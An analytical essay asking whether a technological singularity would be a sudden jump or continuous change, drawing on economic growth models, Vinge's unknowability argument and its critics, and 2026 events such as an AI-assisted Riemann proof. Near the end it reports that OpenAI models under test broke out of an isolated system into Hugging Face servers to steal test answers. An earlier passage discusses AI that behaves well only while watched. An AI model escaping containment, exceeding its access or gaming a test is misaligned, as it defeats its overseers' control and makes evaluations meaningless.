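Much changed in Britain despite the modest rates. The population roughly tripled between 1750 and 1850. Coal-fired blast furnaces reached south Staffordshire in 1766, and within a generation they had transformed its economy and landscape. Flames lit the sky at night and smoke darkened it by day, and people began to call the district the Black Country. According to Mokyr, families, churches, working lives and the ways people chose their rulers also changed faster than ever before over the same period.

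In *Was There an Industrial Revolution?*, R. M. Hartwell calls his own question absurd because factories differ so obviously from farms, and industrial workers from peasants. Those differences are real, but they are between the start and the end of the change, so they can't show whether the change was continuous.

Slow growth can transform much of ordinary life if it lasts. *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2024) quotes a 1991 book review in which McCloskey says that the "bread, ships, and innocent amusement" available to an ordinary person increased by a factor of 12 over a century and a half. An increase of that size takes growth of about 1.7 per cent a year.

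Growth after 1760 was also new in that it lasted, whereas earlier periods of growth had ended in stagnation or decline. People noticed the growth at the time. The merchant and statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote in 1814 that the progress of manufactures over the previous thirty years "exceeds all credibility". But as Mokyr points out, nobody in 1815 could tell whether this was a temporary boom or the start of something permanent. If a difference in kind depends on how long the growth lasts, it can't be dated to a particular day.

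Historians who believe in gradual change can still use a date such as 1760 as a turning point. In *Continuity and discontinuity in the history of science*, Agassi (1981) compares turning points, as these historians see them, to the equator, which is a useful landmark even though geographers put it there and the approach to it is continuous. Gradual change can still add up to a large difference, as the climate does between Norway and Brazil.

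### Shalizi's singularity in the past

The statistician Cosma Shalizi has argued that the singularity already happened and was the Industrial Revolution. In a 2010 post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, he finds each feature that people expect of a singularity in the long nineteenth century, which he says was over by the end of 1918. In his account, technology grew exponentially but so unpredictably that even geniuses failed to extrapolate it far ahead. Human ecology, mentality and social organisation went through disorienting changes. Old limits of space and time disappeared, and people embraced the fusion of humanity with machines.

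The list also includes vast, inhuman systems that process information and control what people do, which Shalizi identifies as the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracy, public or private. They tend to expand, drawing in more of the world, and they treat people, even the ones who make them up, as disposable. He calls the whole idea a "semi-crank pet notion", but the argument is more useful than that suggests.

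One obvious objection to Shalizi's comparison is that markets and bureaucracies are much older than 1800, which is also Hewson's objection to Polanyi. Shalizi can answer that their scale was new. A second objection is harder to answer, because Vinge made superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and Shalizi himself says that his systems are not intelligent as people experience intelligence. Anyone who uses Vinge's definition can reject the comparison on that ground alone.

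But that reply implies that explosive technology, a transformed society and failed forecasts can all occur without a singularity, so none of them is evidence that one is under way. If Shalizi is right instead, a singularity can happen while income per head never grows much faster than 2 per cent a year, and people can describe the world on both sides of it. One of the four assumptions in the usual picture, that no path connects the two states, would then be plainly false.

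### Hanson's growth modes

Other writers have looked beyond the Industrial Revolution for a pattern in world output over thousands or millions of years, and have interpreted it differently.

The economist Robin Hanson treats history as a series of exponential growth modes, each much faster than the one before. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fits three modes to estimates that cover two million years. World output doubles about every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in the farming mode and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. The world economy has never sustained the industrial rate, because in this model the present is still a mixture of farming and industry.

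How long a transition lasts depends mainly on how fast the new mode grows. Suppose the outputs of the two modes add together. For the faster mode to go from a tenth of the total to nine-tenths, its size relative to the slower one must rise from 1:9 to 9:1, which is a factor of 81, or a little more than six doublings. With a doubling time of 909 years, the transition to farming takes roughly 5,800 years. The transition to industry would take about 40 years.

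Hanson's own fit is more flexible than simple addition and gives a slower industrial transition. Farming replaced hunting, but industry complemented farming, since factory workers still need food. In this version, the industrial mode only becomes dominant around 2020, more than two centuries after it began. Part of the delay may come from adding up countries that industrialised at different times, which makes sharp national changes look gradual in the world total.

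Even so, output never jumps in this model. It is a sum of exponentials, so its curve is smooth and has no kinks. The "steps" are long periods with a nearly constant growth rate, joined by shorter periods in which the rate climbs.

Hanson draws a forecast from the pattern, which he calls weak. He extrapolates from two transitions. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Another speed-up of the same size would give a growth mode in which output doubles every nine to sixteen days, and he thinks it might appear within a century.

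### One accelerating curve

Michael Kremer's 1993 model needs no separate modes. It starts from the idea that more people think of more inventions, so that technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to population. It adds the assumption, from Malthus, that better technology feeds more people and doesn't make them richer, so that population grows at a percentage rate proportional to the rate of improvement in technology. If N is population and T is the level of technology,

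(dT/dt)/T = aN and (dN/dt)/N = b × (dT/dt)/T

and therefore dN/dt = abN². This is the growth equation with an exponent of 2, the same curve that von Foerster fitted. No break is needed to explain why growth was slow for so long and then fast.

A contributor to *Phase transitions and AGI* cites another test in favour of Kremer's model. Rising seas cut several populations off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If more people means more ideas, the larger populations should have developed more technology. By about 1500, the Old World was ahead of the Americas, the Americas were ahead of Australia, and Australia was ahead of Tasmania. This matches the order of their population sizes, although with so few cases it could have other explanations.

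The economist David Roodman fitted a more careful version to gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces. Roodman set it out in the discussion of Ben Garfinkel's post *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He writes the growth rate as

g = s × y^B

where y is output and s is a constant. This is the growth equation again, with B equal to the exponent p minus one, so any B above zero leads to a finite-time blow-up. Kremer's population model has B = 1, but Roodman's estimate for output since 10,000 BCE is about 0.55.

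Roodman's main contribution was to model the random shocks. Any curve fits history if an error term covers whatever the curve misses. Roodman remarks that even the Manhattan skyline would fit a curve that way. A real test has to specify what the errors should look like. For example, they shouldn't all fall on the same side of the curve for centuries. In his model, as in life, a good or bad decade also changes the starting point for later growth.

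Roodman then checked whether the apparent steps in history could be noise around one smooth curve. When he fitted the model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10 per cent probability of output as high as the actual figure for 1820. He took this as a sign that the smooth curve is too simple and that growth may well accelerate in episodes. The result is suggestive, but most statisticians would want stronger evidence.

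In *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015), Ron Nielsen fits hyperbolic curves, which reach infinity at a finite date, to world and regional output and reports finding no take-offs from stagnation to growth. This conflicts with what most economic historians believe about Britain. A curve can also fit total output well without showing a change in what drives it.

Whichever model is right about the period before the industrial take-off, richer people began to have fewer children from about 1880, so more output no longer led to more people. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that published research on long-run growth, points out that this broke the feedback loop that the accelerating models depend on.

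### Too little data to choose

Garfinkel doubts that anyone can tell from the figures whether growth accelerated steadily for ten thousand years or was slow and irregular until some barrier gave way. For most of history there are no measurements of world output. Hanson's series, for instance, joins modern output figures to uncertain population estimates for much earlier periods.

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the world economy. It used a series assembled by the economist Brad DeLong, with some changes, as did Hanson, so any agreement between the two analyses adds little evidence. Hanley (2025), in *Critique of 'Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history'*, finds major differences between historical series not only for antiquity but for any time before 1970.

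Garfinkel leans towards a change of regime, for reasons that don't depend on the totals. The Industrial Revolution began in one small part of the world, while China, with perhaps thirty times as many people as Britain, made little technological progress at the time. This is hard to explain if more people produce more ideas. Fossil fuels also removed a limit on useful energy, nearly all of which had come from plants that people ate, fed to animals or burned.

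Even the shape of recent growth is disputed. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find strong evidence that productivity (output for given amounts of labour and capital) rises by similar amounts over time rather than by similar percentages. If so, its percentage growth rate falls as its level rises.

Choosing between steps and a single curve wouldn't settle what comes next. Roodman points out that Hanson's modes also lead towards a singularity if the pattern continues, since each mode would be shorter and faster than the last. The dispute also matters less than it seems to the question of jumps, because both models describe very large changes in the growth rate and neither requires output to skip any level.

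### Steps and slopes

Whether a change looks like a step depends on how long it lasted compared with the period on the chart. On a two-metre-wide chart of Hanson's two million years, the seventy years from 1760 to 1830 occupy less than a tenth of a millimetre, about the width of a hair, so any change in them looks vertical. On a 17-centimetre-wide chart of 1700 to 1870, the same years take up seven centimetres.

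The figures below come from a list of doubling times in Paul Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth*, which also relies on DeLong's estimates.

| Year | World output (year 0 = 1) | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 2 | 0.07% |
| 1570 | 4 | 0.12% |
| 1765 | 8 | 0.35% |
| 1860 | 16 | 0.7% |
| 1900 | 32 | 1.7% |
| 1940 | 64 | 1.7% |
| 1960 | 128 | 3.5% |
| 1975 | 256 | 4.7% |
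| 1995 | 512 | 3.5% |

On a chart 20 centimetres wide and 20 high, the line stays within about a centimetre of the bottom for the first 19 centimetres and climbs the rest of the way in the last one. Yet even in the fastest period, from 1960 to 1975, output grew by about 0.4 per cent a month, and people who lived through it experienced an economic boom, not a sudden jump.

Averaging can also create steps. On a chart, the British growth rates in the earlier table would show steps at 1760, 1800 and 1830, whatever happened from year to year, because the historians divided the period at those dates.

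A forecast that history will jump can be checked only if it specifies a time scale. If Hanson's next growth mode doubled output every nine to sixteen days, output would grow about a thousandfold in three to five months. This would appear as a step in annual statistics but as growth of 4 to 8 per cent a day in daily figures.

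## Whether greater-than-human minds make the future unknowable

Even a steep growth curve doesn't show whether people can describe what lies further along it. Vinge thought they could not, for a separate reason that he first met as a problem in writing fiction. He never wrote the sequel to his story "Bookworm, Run!", which would have followed the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that nobody else could write that story either. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article about advanced AI on the reference site Arbital, opens with a passage in which Vinge says that writers face this problem whenever they imagine an intelligence greater than our own. He went further in the Wired interview *Singular Visionary*, calling things "completely unknowable beyond that point".

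His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Minds far more intelligent than ours will come into existence and shape most of what happens.
2. Those minds will stand to us as we stand to goldfish.
3. A goldfish cannot understand anything about human affairs.
4. Therefore, people today cannot know anything about what happens once those minds exist.

Vinge argues that a time traveller who brought Mark Twain to the present could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but nobody could ever explain it to a goldfish. The second premise is therefore about what kind of learners we are as well as how much will have changed.

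In the weak sense of "unknowable", people cannot predict the future, which is ordinary ignorance. Sullivan (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, points out that people in 1798 could not predict how 1898 would turn out, and that people in 1898 did no better with 1998. On Sullivan's reading, Vinge was worried about a stronger sense, in which people could not even imagine the possibilities. They would then be unable to describe the future as well as unable to predict it.

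The argument was tested most thoroughly in 1998, when Hanson invited 34 people to comment on it and thirteen did, as he reports in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge replied to them, and anyone could then join a two-week discussion on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Vinge noticed that these commentators mostly doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas people he had talked to before mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human.

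### Whether superhuman minds would run everything

The physicist Michael Nielsen thought it far from certain that a superhuman AI would be "dominant", which he defined as taking control of every area in which people care about being in charge. Very intelligent beings may lack the wish or the ability to run other people's lives. Richard Feynman, for instance, never ran for president. Either humans or bacteria could be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on the definition. If superhuman machines pursued things that people don't compete for, parts of human life could stay much the same and as predictable as they are now.

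Vinge thought it plausible that superhuman minds would live elsewhere. He suggested they might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. But he joked that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck in our territory. The joke has a serious point, since people keep their own niche only if every powerful newcomer leaves it alone.

### What separates people from goldfish

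Hanson attacked the second premise. He rejected the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which no creature can understand another well above it. He argued that goldfish don't understand people mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought about anything. Humans have general language, and theories of language, logic and computation sharply distinguish general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, from much more restricted ones. A mind's ability to grasp the general nature of another depends on whether it can think abstractly at all and on how much it knows about minds. The most competitive new minds might require concepts that nobody has yet, but Hanson saw little reason to think that nobody could explain those concepts to us.

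In a related argument, Sullivan compared people to general-purpose computers, because both can follow any step-by-step procedure. On this view, a superhuman mind would differ from ours as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes, whereas a goldfish would be more like a wristwatch.

A person with enough paper could work through any program by hand, but this proves less than it seems to. A modern processor completes a billion steps in about a second, while a person doing one step a second would need more than thirty years. The person could also carry out every step correctly without finding out what the program was for. Hanson's partial answer was that groups already understand and manage things too complex for any one member. But he admitted in *Incomprehensible Minds* (Hanson, 1998) that the apparent generality of human thought had "seduced" him.

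According to the same post, existing sciences of mind let people imagine a wide range of possible minds, each with its strengths and weaknesses. For superhuman minds to be incomprehensible, the world would have to start producing minds outside that range before it had produced many of those within it, and the minds outside it would have to turn out to be the important ones. This could happen, but the comparison with goldfish is not evidence that it will.

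In the 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (hosted online by The Decoder), Vinge's evidence is mainly that our successors would think much faster than we do. Yet Vinge allowed that people might understand a mind that was like a human's but faster. Bailey (1998), in *Strong vs Weak SIs and the Incomprehensiblity Issue*, distinguishes "weak" superintelligences, which people could understand, from "strong" ones, which they could not. Bailey says that whether strong ones are possible depends on whether some knowledge is forever beyond human beings. Nobody in the exchange had a way to find out. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, called a debate between rival analogies "basically unresolvable".

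The programmer Hal Finney (1998), in *Singularity*, a post to the mailing list, accepted the analogy, with insects in place of goldfish, and concluded that the third premise fails. Insects probably don't understand anything, but they often predict human behaviour at the level of detail that matters to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and some people do try to catch them. Fleas and cockroaches have done very well alongside us. Even if we are like insects to our successors, we might correctly predict some simple things about them. But insects also fly into electric lamps, which nothing in their evolution prepared them for, so predicting some things correctly doesn't guarantee safety.

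Hanson concluded that there is no sharp horizon and that our view of the future fades into a fog of possibilities, as it always has. This matters for the picture of two states with a gap between them, because a view that fades gradually has no point where one state ends and the other begins.

### A reason to steer

Bostrom argued that anyone convinced that people can know nothing about the world after the singularity would have no reason to try to make it go well, because they would have no grounds to think any action today more likely to help than any other.

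This shows that nobody can consistently hold the strong claim and also give advice. Vinge did give advice, as the subtitle of his 1993 essay, "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", indicates. The argument doesn't prove that the future is predictable, because wanting to influence the future doesn't make it possible to do so.

Bostrom also proposed forecasting the future by asking what values the creators of the first superintelligences will have. He reasoned that people will create these minds, or become them, and so should be able to influence what the minds value. With very advanced technology, the minds could then make the world conform to their values. In this view, which he called the track hypothesis, each plausible value defines a track, and history, once on a track, runs towards the state that contains as much as possible of whatever that value favours.

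He thought that some predictions would hold across many possible futures. In his view, a superintelligence would probably spread into space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, it would reach a star 100 light years away after 200 years. He also thought that if several independent superintelligences competed, people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour.

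Bostrom acknowledged two gaps in the method. People might know that a superintelligence wanted to maximise pleasure, say, and still be unable to calculate which arrangement of matter would do it. They might also have no idea what it would feel like to live in the result.

### Limits on any mind

Nielsen argued that people can rule out many possibilities even if they can predict little. He calls an event predictable when people have grounds for giving different probabilities to different outcomes. The 1996 American presidential election was predictable in this sense because, before the vote, people could say that Bill Clinton was very likely, though not certain, to beat Bob Dole. Ruling out a possibility is the extreme case, in which people give it a probability of nearly zero.

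Some things are physically impossible for any mind. According to special relativity, anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past. There is no evidence that this is possible and good reason to think that it isn't. In 1982, physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Their proof used only elementary facts known since the 1920s, so people can discover new limits on future technology without new physics.

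Others come from the theory of computation. In a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, the solver gets a short description of an enormous circuit of logic gates and has to work out its output. If each gate's label has 300 binary digits, the circuit can have about 10⁹⁰ gates, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Theorists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve every case efficiently. Nielsen says the proof also covers quantum computers. Most theorists would expect quantum computers to have the same limit, but nobody has proved it.

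These results count against a claim that Vinge once made, or perhaps gave to a fictional character, that after the singularity any goal a human could state might be achievable if success could be measured objectively. Vinge agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could attain. But Nielsen conceded that such limits are not the most interesting ones. They leave open how political and economic institutions would develop, which people can hardly forecast even for their own societies.

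### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson about the goldfish analogy. He claimed only that superhuman intelligence could plausibly arise after a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He still found this mild version very credible. But progress could be much harder to understand than it was in the past without being impossible to understand, and the mild version includes no point at which understanding stops.

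Vinge's intuition still favoured the strong version. Hanson's (1998) *Singularity*, a post about the timing of the change, includes one of Vinge's reasons, which was that higher technologies might allow "styles of cognition" radically different from ours. Other reasons relied on an analogy with distributed systems, in which many linked computers share the work. Vinge conceded that several of his reasons depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, which makes them an awkward basis for the view that nobody can know this.

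Over five or ten years, he had also come to see more merit in what he called a "more level-headed view", in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human being. An immense amount of unconscious work would support it, so the superhuman would seem much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. This kind of superhuman is fairly easy to imagine because much human thinking already happens outside awareness.

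Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block and that many of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to analyse the world after the singularity. He asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Vinge didn't, but he said that he enjoyed such speculation and that it would be a matter of life and death if the takeoff was soft. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September, even ranked his scenarios by likelihood. He put a very hard takeoff first and, second, a future with no singularity because nobody learns to manage very complex software.

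By then, Hanson had accepted that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", and he found it hard to object to the milder wording. But he thought little remained of the original idea. On the day he forwarded the message, he complained that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come with superhumans.

Vinge used the strong wording in interviews. He told Jayme Lynn Blaschke, in an interview for Strange Horizons, that the world afterwards is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity". In 2008 he told David Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, that he probably believed more strongly than most people in an event horizon that nobody can see beyond, and he brought up the goldfish again. He also defended the term "singularity" to Socrates, the host of Singularity Weblog, as a good name for "vast and unknowable change". He still held this intuition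 after admitting that he couldn't prove it.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky has used chess to explain how people can know something important about a mind that surpasses theirs. Arbital develops the example with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making the predicted moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have known its moves in advance. But they knew it would try to win, and they could expect it to beat most opponents.

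Knowing which moves a chess program will make is separate from knowing whether it will win, as an imaginary program called RandomBlue illustrates. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, a spectator assigns a probability to every legal option. With twenty legal moves and no idea which is best, that might be 5 per cent each. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to the spectator's probabilities. At every turn, the spectator has exactly the same expectations about both programs' next moves, but still expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

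An unexpected move by Deep Blue is a bad sign for its opponent, because the program has probably found something that the spectator missed, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. A spectator with unlimited computing power could work out the result from the moves, but a real one has to rely on knowing what each program is designed to do.

Chess ratings put numbers on this kind of prediction. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

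1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo rating formula, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 0.91, and a player with an 800-point lead has one of 0.99. The ratings come only from earlier results, so someone who barely knows the rules can make the forecast. But when two players have equal ratings, the formula gives each 0.5, however good they are. Similarly, people who could confidently predict that a superintelligence would get its way against them might have no idea which of two equal superintelligences would prevail.

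### What people could know at each level

The chess example describes one game in two ways, by its result and by its moves. A world with superhuman minds would have more levels of description than a chess game, and prediction at each level would depend on a different condition.

| Level of description | What people could know in advance | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Some things that no mind will do, such as signal faster than light | Present physics is right about those limits |
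| Use of resources | That the minds will gather energy and materials and use them efficiently | Their goals require energy and materials, and no rival or rule stops them |
| Goals | Roughly what kind of world they will bring about | Somebody knows what they want, they go on wanting it, and they can get it |
| Particular inventions | What some inventions will do, but seldom how they will work | Somebody can state the purpose, and physics allows it |
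| What experience is like | Very little | The new minds closely resemble human ones |

The second row doesn't depend on knowing the minds' final goals. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine. They could guess what its metal pipes and superconducting cables were for without knowing the machine's overall purpose, because hard pipes keep their shape and superconductors carry electricity efficiently.

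Anyone who could specify an invention in full would already have invented it, just as anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves would play chess at least as well as Deep Blue. In 1900, someone could reasonably have predicted that medicine would find a cure for pneumonia, since doctors were looking for one, but nobody could have predicted that it would come from a mould.

Bostrom writes that people today have no realistic feel for the inner life of a human with greatly enhanced abilities. But they may still be able to predict what such a being would do. People who live near a bat cave, for example, can predict when the bats will fly out without knowing what it is like to be a bat.

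A novelist needs the last two rows most, because a story about a superhuman mind has to show its ideas and what it is like to have them. Campbell may well have been right that nobody could write Vinge's story. In arguing for the opaque wall, Vinge extends that difficulty to every other level, where conditions differ.

### When nobody knows the goals

The row on goals is the most valuable to a forecaster and the least certain. Deep Blue's programmers wrote the rule it used to choose moves, and the rules of chess define a win. In 1998, Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would have unintended values only if somebody made a serious mistake. He described one whose only goal was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, and found it implausible only in that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build it.

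However, people may build such a mind without knowing its goals. Developers of current AI systems mostly don't write goals into them. They train the systems until their behaviour scores well, then have to infer from that behaviour what the systems will pursue. Arbital allows for this inference. If a short description covers the results of an agent's past actions, those results may be its goal, and the agent may produce similar results in future.

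Several goals can fit the same record of behaviour. A shop assistant who has never taken money from the till while the manager was watching may care about honesty or about keeping the job. The two explanations predict the same behaviour when the manager is there, but not when the manager is away. A superhuman mind would soon face situations its record doesn't cover.

The 1998 commentators also disagreed about whether a superintelligence's goals would last. Bostrom held that it would not change its most fundamental values. Yudkowsky hoped it would work out what was really good, and thought giving an AI arbitrary goals was a terrible idea. He later gave up this view. Each forecast depended on a theory of how such minds would work, and no such mind had yet been built to test the theory on.

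Even if forecasters don't know the goals of greater-than-human minds, the physical limits still apply. Much of the forecast about resources also holds, since a maker of park benches and a maximiser of pleasure would both need matter and energy. But forecasters can no longer make a single prediction of where things will end up, and have to make a separate one for each possible goal. Bostrom hoped that the list of goals would be fairly short, because he counted only values that influential people were likely to hold. If mistakes are likely, the list must also include any goals that the mistakes could produce, and it may be too long for anyone to write out. Hanson's fog would then be very thick, but its thickness would depend on how well the builders could find out what goals their systems have.

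## What continuity of human understanding implies

Someone born in 1940 has seen the arrival of television, home computers, the internet and chatbots, and at no point did the world stop making sense to them. Their experience shows that understanding can be continuous through a long series of changes, meaning that at every stage somebody could explain the next one, by learnable steps, to the people living then. This seems to count against Vinge's goldfish argument, but it doesn't show that people at the start of the series could have understood the end of it.

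### A chain of small steps

Suppose each generation keeps 95 per cent of its predecessor's concepts and replaces the rest with new ones. The figure is invented, since nobody has measured the real share. The share of the original concepts still in use n generations later is 0.95ⁿ.

| Handovers | Share of the first generation's concepts still in use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
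| 40 | 13% |

Twenty handovers from one generation to the next take about five hundred years. Every generation can talk easily to its children, yet the first and last share little more than a third of their concepts. No handover brings a larger change than any other, so a historian would have no reason to place a break at any particular date.

The figure of 36 per cent depends on every concept being equally likely to disappear. If instead 60 per cent of concepts, such as mother, hunger and north, never disappear, all the turnover happens among the other 40 per cent. Each generation can still keep 95 per cent of its predecessor's concepts, but after twenty handovers the first and last generations share about 63 per cent, and the share never falls below 60 per cent however many handovers follow. So how much the first generation could understand of the last depends on which concepts change as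 well as how many.

People can also learn new concepts. If every step is learnable, a woman from the first generation who learns everything new in each later generation in turn, and forgets nothing, will understand the twentieth handover as well as anyone born after it. In that case, being able to follow each step does lead to understanding the end.

Lack of time or ability could stop her. If she needs five years to learn what is new in each handover, twenty handovers take a century. And if each generation can hold slightly more in mind than the last, its members may find the next step easy when she can no longer learn it.

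Kurzweil expects people's abilities to grow along with what they have to learn. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he predicts that people will be thinking about things that no human could have thought about twelve months earlier. This would help those who expand their minds, though it leaves open whether they would still be the same people. Anyone who does not would be unable to understand even one year's change.

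### When a generation's change takes a year

The speed of the steps matters too. Suppose an adult has 40,000 concepts, so each handover brings 2,000 new ones. Over 25 years, that is one new concept every four or five days, which most people would hardly notice. Over one year, it is five or six a day, about the pace of a hard-working language student. Over a month, it is more than sixty a day, which nobody could keep up for long.

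The number of new concepts rises smoothly in all three cases. Understanding fails when that number grows faster than people can learn, and when this happens depends on the learner. Hanson pointed out that groups can manage what no one member understands, so no single person has to learn everything. A society can therefore absorb new concepts faster than any of its members can, but each member then understands a smaller part of the whole.

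A real case arose on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. These points govern how the prime numbers are spread out. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. The organisation that develops Lean and the community that maintains its library of mathematics certified the proof the day after its release.

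Nobody had read the proof, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why mathematicians could still trust the check. A small piece of software called the kernel compares every step with the basic rules of logic. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the proof. Alpöge said that Claude had often "outpaced" him and had made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

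For a time, then, people knew that the hypothesis was true without knowing why. But much of the difficulty came from padding. Alpöge had said that the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages and reports that Alpöge soon admitted that the larger figure was a joke and that most of the proof was probably unnecessary. Nine days after the release, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reported that one team had cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original.

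A mathematician who absorbed 500 lines a day would need 93 years for the full version and five months for the short one. Mathematicians expect something close to five months. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says they will spend the next few months studying the proof to understand how it works. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, also expects understanding to take time.

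A five-month delay in understanding a proof matters if such proofs keep coming, even if people eventually understand each one they study. If one arrived every month and each took a team five months to digest, it would take five teams to keep up. With only four, the backlog of unread proofs would grow every year, and mathematics would contain more and more results that people could use but not explain.

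### A horizon for each observer

Alexander Chislenko, one of the thirteen people who commented on Vinge's idea in 1998, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies a particular observer, allows many possible points of entry, and has no fixed position. For example, a retired accountant may have lost track of finance in the 1990s and of telephones around 2010, while her granddaughter follows both easily but has no idea how a farm works. The accountant could move her own horizon by taking an evening class.

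Chislenko thought that most people had already reached the singularity. They had never tried to understand how civilisation as a whole was changing, so a future mixture of people and intelligent machines would confuse them about as much as the present did. He also thought that large research organisations might come to understand and predict the whole system better than anyone had before, even if individuals became less able to do so.

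A horizon of this kind can't divide history into a before and an after, because people reach it at different times, and even two neighbours can be on opposite sides of it.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman describes a singularity that people live through gradually. He writes, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", but so far he finds it "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He says wonders become routine, as people quickly stop being amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph and start wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. Progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, he says, but it is "one smooth curve". He expects people in the 2030s to still love their families, play games and swim in lakes, which would put these among the concepts that never disappear.

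Altman's evidence shows that people get used to things, which is easier than understanding them. People use lifts, for example, without knowing what holds them up. The essay's best example is a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago, who would call many modern jobs fake. He would be right that we have plenty of food and great luxuries, but he would not understand why an insurance claim or a software test matters to anybody. About forty generations separate him from us, and if each shared 95 per cent of its concepts with the next, he would share 13 per cent of ours. Altman expects the jobs of a thousand years from now to seem just as fake to us, but important to the people who do them.

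The essay also depends on people adapting as fast as they need to. Altman suggests that AI might do a decade of research in a year, or in a month. At the faster rate, twenty-five years of change would take two and a half months. His main historical evidence that people would cope is the change in jobs after the Industrial Revolution, which took generations. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Altman tries to persuade readers that everything will be fine, when by default it will not be. Altman does expect whole classes of jobs to disappear and says that the industry must still solve serious safety problems, so the gentleness he predicts is mostly in how the change feels from year to year.

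### The announcements of 2026

Several well-known people said in 2026 that the singularity had begun or was close. In *AI singularity explained*, an article for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, Harsh Shivam treats Altman's July announcement as a claim about a word, not about a new capability. He compares it with other statements from that year and with researchers' replies. These people used "singularity" to mean quite different things.

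| Speaker | Position in 2026 | What the singularity seems to be |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | It has begun | A gradual period in which AI helps to speed up progress, including its own |
| Elon Musk, xAI and Tesla | It has arrived | The arrival of superintelligence |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | We are in its "foothills" | Something still ahead, with today's AI agents as a dress rehearsal |
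| James Barrat, author on AI risk | Altman is right | AI slipping out of human control |
| Brian Jackson, Info-Tech Research Group | Not yet | AI that escapes control, sets its own goals and can sustain itself |
| Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley | Not yet | AI that does a large part of AI research |

Barrat and Jackson drew opposite conclusions from the same event. That July, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated computer system and into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test. Barrat took this as evidence that people had lost control. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Jackson said that the models had been working on a task set by humans and that OpenAI had still been able to shut them down. They agreed on what had happened but disagreed about how much loss of control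 the word "singularity" requires.

Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman with Kurzweil, saying that Altman describes gradual change and Kurzweil an unmistakable break. This overstates their disagreement, since Kurzweil has said that the singularity is not a discrete event.

Musk has announced the singularity's arrival more than once. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* mentions a declaration in January, and he posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that in November, two days after the Riemann proof came out, he wrote "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". A jump between two states can't happen on three separate dates, though a period could include all three as milestones. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied to the last post that there were still no cars that could drive themselves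 in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

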